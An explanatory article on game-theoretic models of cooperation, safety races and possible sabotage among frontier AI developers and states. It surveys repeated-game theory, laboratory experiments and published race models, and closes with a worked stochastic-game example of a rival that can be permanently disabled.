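# Game-theoretic models of cooperation among AI developers who can sabotage or attack each other

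## What is being modelled, and what does a repeated game assume?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists and political scientists use it to explain how rivals cooperate when no higher authority can enforce a bargain. The companies and states that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position. The standard explanation is that rivals who expect to deal with each other repeatedly have a reason to cooperate, because whoever cheats now can be punished later. This works only if the cheated party still exists and can punish the cheater, and some of the things AI developers could do to each other might leave the victim unable to retaliate.

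### The players and what they can do to each other

The players are developers, meaning companies or states that build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as any government that runs its own AI program or backs companies in its country. Whether the developers are companies or states often matters, because two companies in the same country are subject to the same courts and police, whereas two states have armies and no courts or police in common.

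Developers could gain a good deal if all of them finished their safety tests before releasing a model and left each other's computers alone. Each would run a smaller risk of a disaster and spend less on guarding against the others. None would fall behind for being careful, which is what happens to a developer that holds back alone.

The hostile moves open to a developer range from copying files to bombing facilities. Sabotage is any deliberate action that slows, damages or disables a rival's AI work, whether by cyberattack or physical attack. Theft differs from sabotage because the victim still has whatever the thief copied. A developer may not need either if it has a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for it to impose its will on all rivals.

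For the theory of repeated games, one property of these moves counts for more than the rest: whether the victim can recover and answer.

| Move | Example | Can the victim still answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a rival's work | Copying the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Yes. It keeps its own copy, its staff and its computers |
| Disrupting the work | Corrupting data or crashing a training run | Usually, after a delay |
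| Cutting off inputs | Blocking the sale of chips or the supply of power | Yes at first, less so as the old chips wear out |
| Using force | Destroying data centers | It depends on what survives, and on what else the victim has |
| Exploiting a large lead | Using far better AI to disable a rival's networks or weapons | Possibly never |

The violence of a move is a poor guide to whether other players can still respond afterwards. A nuclear-armed state that loses all its data centers can still retaliate with devastating force, while a start-up that loses its only data center may close. A rival's growing lead destroys nothing as it develops, but it could eventually leave everyone else unable to respond.

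### One round: the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate (keep their mutual promise of restraint) or defect (break it by cutting corners on safety or interfering with the other). The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A defects | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 10 by defecting and only 6 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this game, called the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect and get 2 each, although they would get 6 each if both cooperated.

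Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either side could raise its payoff from 6 to 10 by defecting. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Robert Axelrod (1984) adds to the definition the condition that players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. This game meets that condition, since alternating between 10 and 0 averages 5, which is less than 6.

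Competition over AI may not have this structure. A developer that thought rushing would probably end in catastrophe for itself might prefer caution whatever its rival did, and then there would be no dilemma. But the dilemma is the hard case, and the one that repeating the game is supposed to solve.

### Many rounds: the discount factor and grim trigger

In the repeated game, A and B play the same game round after round. To compare a gain today with losses later, game theorists use a discount factor, δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1 that is the present value of one point in the next round. With δ = 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. One point in every round forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) now, so 6 points a round forever at δ = 0.9 are worth 60.

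Axelrod says later payoffs count for less because people care less about what is far off and because there is always some chance that the players will not meet again. The discount factor δ is the weight a player gives to the next payoff multiplied by the probability that the game continues. A developer that values next year's payoff at 95 percent of this year's, and sees a 20 percent chance that the rivalry will be over by then, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

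The simplest strategy that makes use of the future is grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects, then never cooperate again. Suppose B plays it. If A cooperates for good, A earns

6 + 6δ + 6δ² + … = 6/(1 − δ).

If A defects now, it gets 10 once and then 2 in every later round, because B never forgives:

10 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 6/(1 − δ) ≥ 10 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 6 ≥ 10 − 8δ, and so

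δ ≥ (10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

Defecting gains A 4 points in the current round but loses it 4 points in every later round. At δ = 0.5, cooperating and defecting are worth the same. At δ = 0.8, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 18; at δ = 0.3, cooperating is worth about 8.6 and defecting about 10.9. The threshold also depends on how severe the punishment is. If mutual hostility gave A 5 points a round instead of 2, it would deter A much less, and cooperation would require a δ of at least 0.8.

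B's threat is also credible. Once both sides expect hostility, hostility is each side's best reply, so B has no reason to back down.

Grim trigger is one of many strategies that can sustain mutual restraint, and mutual restraint is one of many outcomes that can last. The general result, called the folk theorem, is that if the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can persist as an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided it gives each player more, on average, than the others could hold that player down to. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a demanding version for two players, in which every punishment must be in the punisher's own interest when it is carried out. For three or more players, they needed a further condition, which lets the group reward those who punish.

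With the payoffs above, a hostile B can hold A to 2 at worst. Steady restraint, which gives each developer 6, can therefore be an equilibrium if both are patient enough. An arrangement in which A defects every other round and B tolerates it can also be one, with average payoffs of 8 for A and 3 for B. Permanent hostility is an equilibrium however patient they are. The folk theorem shows which outcomes could last, but it gives no reason to expect the good outcome rather than the bad ones.

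### What the argument needs

The argument requires that the players face the same game in every round, that neither knows which round will be the last, that each notices when the other defects, and that the victim of a defection can still punish it.

A repeated game assumes that players have the same options and payoffs in every round. If cooperating is worthwhile in one round, it is therefore worthwhile in all of them, so a single number, 0.5, is enough to determine whether players should cooperate. This assumption fits AI developers poorly, because each new model changes who is ahead and by how much.

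In theory, a known last round rules out cooperation. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both sides defect there. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that in a prisoner's dilemma with a fixed, finite number of rounds, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect throughout. A race between two AI developers has a known last round if both can see the finishing line coming. In practice, people cooperate more than the theory predicts. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) found that early cooperation varies with the payoffs and the number of rounds, although backward reasoning predicts that there should be none.

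A victim also can't punish a defection until it detects it. In Fudenberg and Maskin's model, players see each other's past actions, but a developer usually can't see a rival's training runs. In an article adapted from his book, Axelrod writes that an arms control agreement is stable only if each side can detect violations before they accumulate so far that the victim's ability to respond no longer deters. If detection is slow, a cheat may be beyond retaliation by the time the victim notices.

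That leaves the victim's ability to punish, which is reflected in the payoff of 2 that A gets in every round after it defects in the calculation above. A gets 2 rather than 10 because B is still in the game and retaliates. Axelrod's analysis assumes that there is "no way to eliminate the other player" and no way to leave the interaction, so each side can always cooperate or defect on the next move. His players may die or go bankrupt by chance, which lowers δ a little for everyone, but none of them can cause this deliberately.

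His best-known historical case fits the condition closely. On the western front in the First World War, small units facing each other for months often refrained from shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. One soldier explained that his side left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy would have retaliated by cutting off their rations. Shelling the wagons would have left the enemy hungry but still able to fire back.

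### Evidence from the laboratory

An experimenter can guarantee all four requirements and then test whether people behave as the theory predicts. Pedro Dal Bó did this in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) with 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. They played prisoner's dilemmas for money, anonymously, through computer terminals. No two students met in more than one match, and Dal Bó arranged the pairings so that a student's choices could not affect how that student's later partners behaved.

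In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in front of everyone after each round to decide whether the match continued. The chance of another round, which corresponds to δ, was 0, 1/2 or 3/4 depending on the treatment, giving expected lengths of one, two and four rounds. In the other half, which served as a control, matches lasted exactly one, two or four rounds and everyone knew the length. If people cooperate more in long games merely because the games are long, cooperation should be similar in both halves. It should differ if the possibility of another round is what matters.

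Excluding the first three matches of each treatment, when students were still learning, they cooperated 9 percent of the time with no chance of another round, 27 percent with a chance of 1/2, and about 38 percent with a chance of 3/4. In the fourth round, students cooperated 35 percent of the time in matches that might continue, but only 11 percent in fixed matches, where that round was the last. Students in the fixed matches also anticipated the end. Even in the first round, 35 percent of them cooperated, compared with 46 percent in the open-ended matches.

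Dal Bó also used two payoff tables whose thresholds, by the formula above, are about 0.54 and 0.45. With a continuation chance of 1/2, mutual cooperation can therefore last under the second table but not the first, though the tables differ by only 10 points in some payoffs. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds where cooperation could last and in 3 percent where it could not. This is good evidence that the threshold matters even to people who have never calculated one. The effect can be modest, however, since four rounds in five fell short of mutual cooperation even under the favorable table.

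In experiments, people cooperate more often when mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but many still don't cooperate. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers and 2,415 subjects. By their seventh repeated game, 14 percent of subjects cooperated in the first round where mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 percent did where it was.

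Doubt about the other player seems to be a large part of what holds people back from cooperating. The threshold of 0.5 assumes that B plays grim trigger, so it ignores the payoff of 0 that A gets if it cooperates and B defects. If A thinks B is equally likely to play grim trigger or to always defect, the formula that Dal Bó and Fréchette use for this case gives a minimum δ of 0.6 with the payoffs above. At δ = 0.55, A needs to be about 69 percent sure that B plays grim trigger before cooperating makes sense, and at δ = 0.8 only about 14 percent sure. In one treatment in the pooled data, very few subjects cooperated even though the continuation chance was 0.75, well above the threshold of 0.5. The loss from cooperating with a defector in that treatment was eight times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. This may be the most relevant result in the survey for developers who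 fear that being caught off guard once could ruin them.

People respond more strongly to the continuation chance when they know their opponent's strategy. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) had people play against a computer program and told them that it followed grim trigger, with payoffs that put the threshold for cooperation at a continuation chance of 0.5. First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 percent at a continuation chance of 0.1 to 76 percent at 0.7, a much steeper climb than in games between people. Still, 52 percent of subjects went back to cooperating at least once after they had defected, which gains nothing against a program that keeps defecting after a single defection.

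These percentages come from students playing for small sums, so they can't be assumed to hold for companies and governments developing AI. The direction of the effects does carry over. Cooperation is more likely when players expect a longer future together and when they are confident that the other side will reciprocate. But in all of these experiments, as long as the match continued, a player whose partner had just cheated had the same two options in the next round. Real developers may not, because a successful defection could take those options away, and the experiments don't show how that possibility affects cooperation.

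## When does the prospect of future dealings keep AI developers careful?

Several groups of researchers have modelled AI developers that can cut corners on safety but cannot attack each other. Their models differ in who the players are and how the race ends, but the researchers largely agree that developers have much less reason to be careful when someone is about to win something large.

### A race run once

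The best-known model does not include future dealings. In *Racing to the Precipice*, circulated in 2013 and published in 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so being careful slows it down, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If it isn't safe, everyone suffers the disaster.

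The teams' choices also depend on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. It ranges from 0, where a rival's safe AI is as good for a team as its own, to 1, where losing is as bad as the disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. The runner-up loses nothing by risking disaster, so it will drop its safety level to 0 if that might win. To stay ahead, the leader can therefore set its safety level no higher than 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. At enmity 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.6. The runner-up would need a safety level below 0.3 to overtake it, and would rather lose to an AI with a 60 percent chance of being safe than win with one that has a less than 30 percent chance.

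The winner's AI is less likely to be safe when there are more teams, because the capability gap between the best two tends to shrink. It is also less likely to be safe when teams know more about capabilities. The table gives the average chance that the winner's AI is safe when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
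| No team knows any capability, even its own | 50% | 20% |
| Every team knows every capability | 33% | 17% |

Lowering its safety level slightly gives a team with no information only a slightly better chance of winning, but it can turn certain defeat into certain victory for a team that knows exactly where its rival stands.

Armstrong and his co-authors reached both conclusions more generally. Extra teams and extra enmity can raise the danger, especially where taking risks matters more than skill, and the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. The second result counts against the hope that inspections will calm a race, but it comes from a game in which teams can respond to what they learn only by cutting safety further.

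### What makes a promise of care easier to keep

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, study companies rather than abstract teams. Companies in most industries have reasons to make safe products, since customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators impose fines. The three, all then at OpenAI, argue that these pressures are weaker in AI, partly because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is. Competition then rewards speed. They list five factors that make companies more likely to be careful on the understanding that others will be too.

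Changing one payoff in the earlier prisoner's dilemma shows how the factors work. The payoff for defecting alone falls from 10 to 5, while the others stay at 6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Developer A now prefers to cooperate if developer B cooperates and to defect if B defects. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability *t*, A's expected payoff is 6*t* from cooperating and 5*t* + 2(1 − *t*) from defecting. Cooperating is at least as good when *t* is two thirds or more.

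| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to keep its word | *t* is higher |
| Shared upside | Mutual cooperation pays well | 6 rises to 7 |
| Low exposure | Cooperating alone costs little | 0 rises to 1 |
| Low advantage | Defecting alone gains little | 5 falls to 4 |
| Shared downside | Mutual defection hurts everyone | 2 falls to 1 |

Any one of the four payoff changes lowers the trust A needs from two thirds to one half. So a developer that has little influence over its rival's reputation may still be able to make cooperation easier, for instance by working with the rival on safety research.

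Askell and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on an advantage to being first, which may not exist. Companies that enter a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. AI development may also be a continuing effort to stay ahead, with no finishing line. In such a race, the further ahead a leader gets, the less it needs to trade safety for speed.

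### Reciprocity when the prize is near or far

In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model the race over many rounds and ask whether responding in kind is enough to keep developers acting safely. The journal version appeared in 2020 as *To Regulate or Not*.

The race takes *W* steps. In each round, a developer either pays to follow safety procedures and completes one step, or skips them at no cost and completes *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The two developers share each round's income from their AI products in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize, *B*. A developer that skips safety throughout the race has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Monitors may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that round.

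Developers follow one of three strategies. An always-safe developer follows the safety procedures in every round, and an always-unsafe developer never does. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. This third strategy is more forgiving than grim trigger because it returns to safety as soon as the rival does.

Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers that tend to imitate whoever is doing better instead of calculating their best reply, and measure how much time the population spends in each strategy. This is a reasonable model of an industry in which firms copy successful competitors, but it less obviously describes two governments.

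If the prize is distant enough, only the income from each round counts. With the payoffs from Han and colleagues' main examples, an unsafe speed of 1.5 and no monitoring, a developer earns the following in each round, before accounting for the risk of disaster:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2(1 − *p*) each on average, where *p* is the chance of disaster, so both do better by being safe when *p* is above 50 percent. Han and colleagues predict that the strategy that spreads will be the one that earns more when a developer is equally likely to meet either strategy. Always-safe earns more than always-unsafe under that condition only when *p* is above about 64 percent. Between 50 and 64 percent, developers would drift into skipping safety even though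 all of them would be better off if none did.

Conditional safety closes that gap. An always-unsafe developer can exploit a conditionally safe one for only one round, because after that both are unsafe. By the formula in the paper, conditional safety spreads whenever the chance of disaster is above 25 percent. That threshold seems too low, because the payoff table leaves out the disasters that conditionally safe developers risk once they start copying an unsafe rival. Including that risk raises the threshold to 50 percent, which is exactly where safety becomes better for both developers, so conditional safety still spreads whenever both would benefit from it.

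Now suppose the prize is close, so the race takes only 10 steps, and one developer skips safety from the start. After one round it has completed 1.5 steps and its conditionally safe rival has completed 1. The rival then drops its own precautions and matches the unsafe developer's speed, but stays half a step behind. The unsafe developer needs about 6.7 rounds to finish and the rival needs 7, so the unsafe developer takes the whole prize. Retaliation reduces its income during the race, but that loss is small compared with *B*.

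This changes the thresholds. Two unsafe developers split the prize just as two safe ones do, but *s* times sooner, so both do better by being safe when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33 percent when *s* = 1.5. But an unsafe developer gets the full prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, while a safe developer gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Across the two kinds of rival, the unsafe strategy therefore wins three times as much, *s* times as fast. Safety spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*), or 78 percent at the same speed, and this threshold is the same for always-safe and conditionally safe developers.

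The simulations fit this. With a near prize and a 75 percent chance of disaster, the population spent 81 percent of its time playing the "always unsafe" strategy. When Han and colleagues raised the chance of disaster to 90 percent, that share fell to zero. With a distant prize and a 75 percent chance of disaster, the share was 13 percent in one simulation and 20 percent in another.

Adding developers widens the range in which the population goes wrong, because one unsafe developer can take the prize from everyone else. With five developers and a speed of 1.5, the paper's formula gives an upper threshold of about 94 percent. Armstrong and his co-authors had already found that adding developers can increase the danger in a model without rounds or imitation, so the result doesn't seem to depend on either feature.

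Han and colleagues conclude that races expected to end soon need outside rewards and penalties, while longer races may largely do without them. They also warn that advertising AGI as imminent could itself make developers less careful. In an article for general readers, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) write that the races due to end soonest will be the most important to regulate. They advise regulators to leave risk-taking alone where the chance of disaster is low enough, but this is harder to accept for the most powerful systems, because in the model a disaster harms only the developer that skipped safety. If a disaster would harm everyone, the level of risk worth tolerating is lower than 33 percent.

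### When knowledge accumulates

A developer in Han's model falls behind during a race, but only its position carries over from one round to the next. Real developers also build up knowledge, which earns money and determines what they can do later. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) object that the usual repeated-game models of arms races don't let weapons or knowledge build up from one period to the next.

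In their own model, two states begin with different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, a state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states. Any discovery might bring transformative AI, which would permanently change the strategic situation. In every later period, the state that got there first receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss. Neither state knows in advance which discovery will bring transformative AI, so there is no known last round from which cooperation could unravel.

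In the deal that Stafford and Trager study, the lagging state stops its research, and the leader shares one older piece of knowledge each time it makes a new discovery. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing permanently, as under grim trigger. The deal resembles the bargain behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons gave up pursuing them in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

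Whether the deal holds depends on the size of the leader's lead. Where small advances in AI bring little benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up anyway. Where they bring more, it keeps researching however far behind it is, and the lead then has to be neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager give a numerical example in which knowledge comes in whole units:

- With a lead of one unit, the laggard thinks it can overtake and refuses the deal.
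- With a lead of two, both sides prefer the deal.
- With a lead of three or more, the leader no longer fears the laggard enough to share anything.

Such a middle range exists only if discoveries come fairly often, any single discovery is unlikely to bring transformative AI, and the gain from winning plus the cost of losing is high. High stakes help here because they make the leader more afraid of losing, and so willing to buy off a laggard that is further behind, even though they usually make rivals race harder. When Stafford and Trager reduce the cost of losing from 4 to 1 in the same example, the leader refuses to share at any lead.

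Paying the laggard in money often works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the laggard takes money and stops researching, the gap grows until it is too far behind to race, and the leader can then stop paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it rejoins the race while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, and the two may never reach a deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to race.

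In a game with future dealings, knowing more about a rival can support restraint, because a state that learns of cheating can punish it. Armstrong and his co-authors found that information does harm in a one-shot race, but Stafford and Trager say this depends on teams knowing exactly what they must do to win, which isn't true of transformative AI at present. They also tested versions of the game in which the laggard can research in secret or the leader can hide its discoveries. Some deals survived in each version, but when the laggard could hide its research, fewer survived than with full information.

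The draft shows that such deals are possible, but it shows less about how likely they are. Many of its results come from examples computed with chosen numbers, and it assumes the two sides can count knowledge in units. The nuclear precedent is also disputed. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that joining the treaty made states less likely to start weapons programs, but also evidence that technical help with civilian nuclear power made some states more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

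### When AGI can end the game in any round

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, begins with a game played once and then repeats it. The report defines AGI as technology that can replace human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance, and assumes that AGI would be a sharp break from existing AI.

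Two states each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that gives less weight to safety. The first to build AGI gets *A*. The other can adopt the technology later, so it gets a smaller positive amount, *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A state that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, a catastrophe penalty, when AGI arrives.

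A state that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) in expected prizes and loses *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual baseline and mutual acceleration, and both states prefer mutual baseline. For example, if *A* = 100, *B* = 20 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table gives one state's expected payoff for these values.

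| What the states do | Catastrophe cost 10 | Catastrophe cost 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This state accelerates alone | 66 | 56 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 24 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 40 |

With a cost of 10, each state accelerates whatever the other does, while with a cost of 20, each accelerates only if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues assume that both states judge the risk alike, which they list as one of the model's limitations. This assumption matters a good deal because if one state puts the cost at 20 and the other at 10, the less worried state will accelerate regardless, and the more worried one, expecting this, will accelerate too and get 40 instead of 24.

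In the repeated version, AGI has a fixed probability of arriving in each round, and its arrival ends the game. If it doesn't arrive, the states collect the returns on their ordinary AI progress and choose again. Suppose those returns are zero whatever the states do, and the catastrophe cost is 10. If the states must commit to one pace until AGI arrives, each one accelerates, no matter how many rounds they expect.

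Restraint can hold if the states can respond to each other's choices. Under grim trigger, once one state accelerates alone, both accelerate in every later round. The state that accelerates first expects a payoff of 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't, while keeping to the baseline is worth 60. Restraint therefore holds as long as the chance that AGI arrives in any one round is below 62.5 percent. At 10 percent, accelerating alone is worth only 51.6.

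Han's model is built quite differently but leads to the same conclusion. A cheat gains only if it wins before the punishment begins, so it also matters how fast the other side notices. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for ten rounds or more, but at 30 percent three rounds are enough. Abraham and colleagues conclude that promises between the United States and China will need some means of verification.

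In the repeated game, a long wait for AGI supports restraint if two states earn more in each round when both keep to the baseline than when both accelerate. If they earn more when both accelerate, which seems possible for companies selling each new model, a long wait makes restraint harder. The game also assumes that acceleration changes who gets AGI but not how soon it arrives. If acceleration did bring AGI sooner, a state that cheated would be more likely to win before anyone could respond.

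### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model of the AI race. Commentators often use this model and conclude that a pause is impossible, but according to the essay, they confuse building a weapon with using one.

In its example, building nuclear weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1 and lets it take 2 from an unarmed rival. If only one state builds, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. Each state does better by building, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the choice is whether to use the weapons, each state gets 0 if neither strikes. A state that strikes first and suffers retaliation gets −2, so it prefers to hold back if the other does. But if the other is going to strike, holding back gives −5 and striking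 as well gives −4, so it prefers to strike.

Game theorists call this second game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will help, and the rabbit if not. The coordination game in the RAND report and the modified example above for the five factors are both stag hunts.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argues that building AI can't be separated from using it. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but with AGI, he writes, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action", so a state that has held back from building it has nothing to retaliate with. He concludes that a state will build AGI unless it thinks the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent.

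*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* accepts that there is no retaliation and replies that the builder's own AI can supply the deterrent. Let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability), *W* the value of winning safely and *D* the size of the loss if control fails. Pausing together gives 0. Building alone gives (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is negative when

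*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

Above that threshold the race is a stag hunt. Ash's threshold of 50 percent is right only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1 percent. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly describe a race to superintelligence between states that put their own survival first as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

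A stag hunt still has a bad equilibrium, though, in which both states race, and near the threshold it is hard to avoid. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, as the essay assumes, pausing makes sense only if a state believes the probability that its rival will pause is at least (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state must be about 81 percent confident that its rival will pause when the risk of losing control is 12 percent, and about 44 percent confident when the risk is 20 percent.

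The essay correctly points out that the threshold for a stag hunt doesn't depend on how bad losing would be, but the confidence a state needs does. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the required confidence rises from 44 percent to about 62 percent. So Ash's fear of a rival that builds in secret keeps much of its force even if he has the wrong game. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay also quotes, made the related argument in 2024 that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too tempting when a lead of months might be permanent.

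The disagreement is therefore mostly about the chance of losing control and the value of winning, neither of which anyone can measure. One reader of the essay objected that a leader might value victory about as highly as they fear catastrophe, perhaps because they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age. That would push the threshold back toward 50 percent. The RAND report's answer, that the race could be either game depending on the numbers, seems the most defensible. It implies that evidence about the risks of AI could change which game the two sides are in, if both believe the evidence.

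### The missing move

None of these models lets a developer disable a rival during the race. In the one-shot race, the runner-up loses because its score is lower. A conditionally safe developer that falls behind can still drop its precautions and match its rival's speed, and a lagging developer whose partner stops sharing knowledge can go back to research. A state in the RAND report can always accelerate when its rival does, and even the losing state receives a positive payoff. Where losing means domination, as in the stag hunt argument, the domination happens only after someone has won.

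So retaliation can come too late, but no rival can destroy the ability to retaliate beforehand. In practice, a developer that expected retaliation might try to do that. Askell and colleagues note that a company far enough ahead could use its lead to undermine competitors, and Stafford and Trager name conflict and sabotage as extensions for later work. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, does give states the option of sabotage, and both use it when they play only once.

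## What happens to cooperation when one attack can disable a rival for good?

In the models so far, a developer that cheats still faces a rival that can respond, if only by racing harder. A developer that could disable its rival would have much less to fear. If the rival eventually recovers, the usual argument for cooperation still applies, but it is weaker. If the rival never recovers, the argument fails, and being patient can even make a developer more inclined to attack.

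### Games in which the situation changes

A stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, can model a developer being disabled. The game is always in one of several states, such as "both developers are active" or "B is disabled". The current state determines the possible payoffs, and the players' choices, together with chance, determine the next state. A repeated game is a stochastic game with a single state, so everyone has the same options in every round and no player can be disabled.

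An absorbing state is a state the players can never leave. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, mention investment decisions and the extraction of exhaustible resources as actions that can have irreversible effects. Permanently disabling a rival would be another example.

A single absorbing state can make a stochastic game behave very differently from a repeated one. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, point out that any game played once can be written as a stochastic game with two states, one of them absorbing. After the players choose, the game moves to the absorbing state, where nothing they do matters. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, which is a game of this kind, both players defect however patient they are. Patience therefore does not guarantee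 cooperation in every stochastic game.

### A rival that may recover

The following example is invented. It keeps the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, but the hostile move is now an attack that disables a rival caught off guard. When both developers are active, they face these choices:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6; both stay active | 0, 10; A is disabled |
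| A attacks | 10, 0; B is disabled | 2, 2; both stay active |

While B is disabled, A gets 10 in every round and B gets 0. At the end of each round, B has a probability *h*, the recovery rate, of regaining the ability to retaliate. Once B recovers, it no longer trusts A, so the two developers attack each other and get 2 each in every round from then on. B's threat to do this is credible because a developer that holds back while the other attacks gets 0 and is disabled.

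Let *V* be the value to A of attacking a peaceful B. A gets 10 now. In the next round, B has either recovered, in which case A gets 2 a round forever, or not, in which case A is where it was before:

*V* = 10 + δ[*h* × 2/(1 − δ) + (1 − *h*)*V*].

Peace is worth 6/(1 − δ). Solving for *V* and requiring that peace be worth at least as much gives 6(1 − δ) + 6δ*h* ≥ 10(1 − δ) + 2δ*h*, which simplifies to

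δ*h*/(1 − δ) ≥ (10 − 6)/(6 − 2) = 1.

The left side is the weight A gives to all rounds after B's recovery, divided by the weight it gives to all rounds before. The right side is A's gain per round while B is disabled, divided by its loss per round after B recovers. B can never hold A's payoff below 2 when both are active, so no harsher strategy would relax the condition.

| Chance of recovery each round (*h*) | Average number of rounds A gets 10 | Lowest δ at which peace holds |
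|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0 | No limit | None |

When *h* is 1, B is back in the next round, and the game is the ordinary repeated game, with its threshold of 0.5. As recovery slows, A has to be more patient for peace to hold. When *h* is 0, A gets 10 a round forever by attacking and 6 a round forever by keeping the peace, so no degree of patience makes peace the better choice. Changing B's strategy wouldn't help either, because a disabled B has no moves.

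The developer in the first section, with a yearly δ of 0.76, would stay peaceful only if its rival had at least a 32 percent chance of recovering each year, which means an average recovery time of at most a little over three years.

Harsher retaliation can make up for a slow recovery. If hostility gave A −94 a round instead of 2, cooperation at a recovery rate of 0.05 would require a δ of only 0.44, down from 0.95. But harsher retaliation makes no difference at *h* = 0, because a disabled rival never recovers and so can't retaliate.

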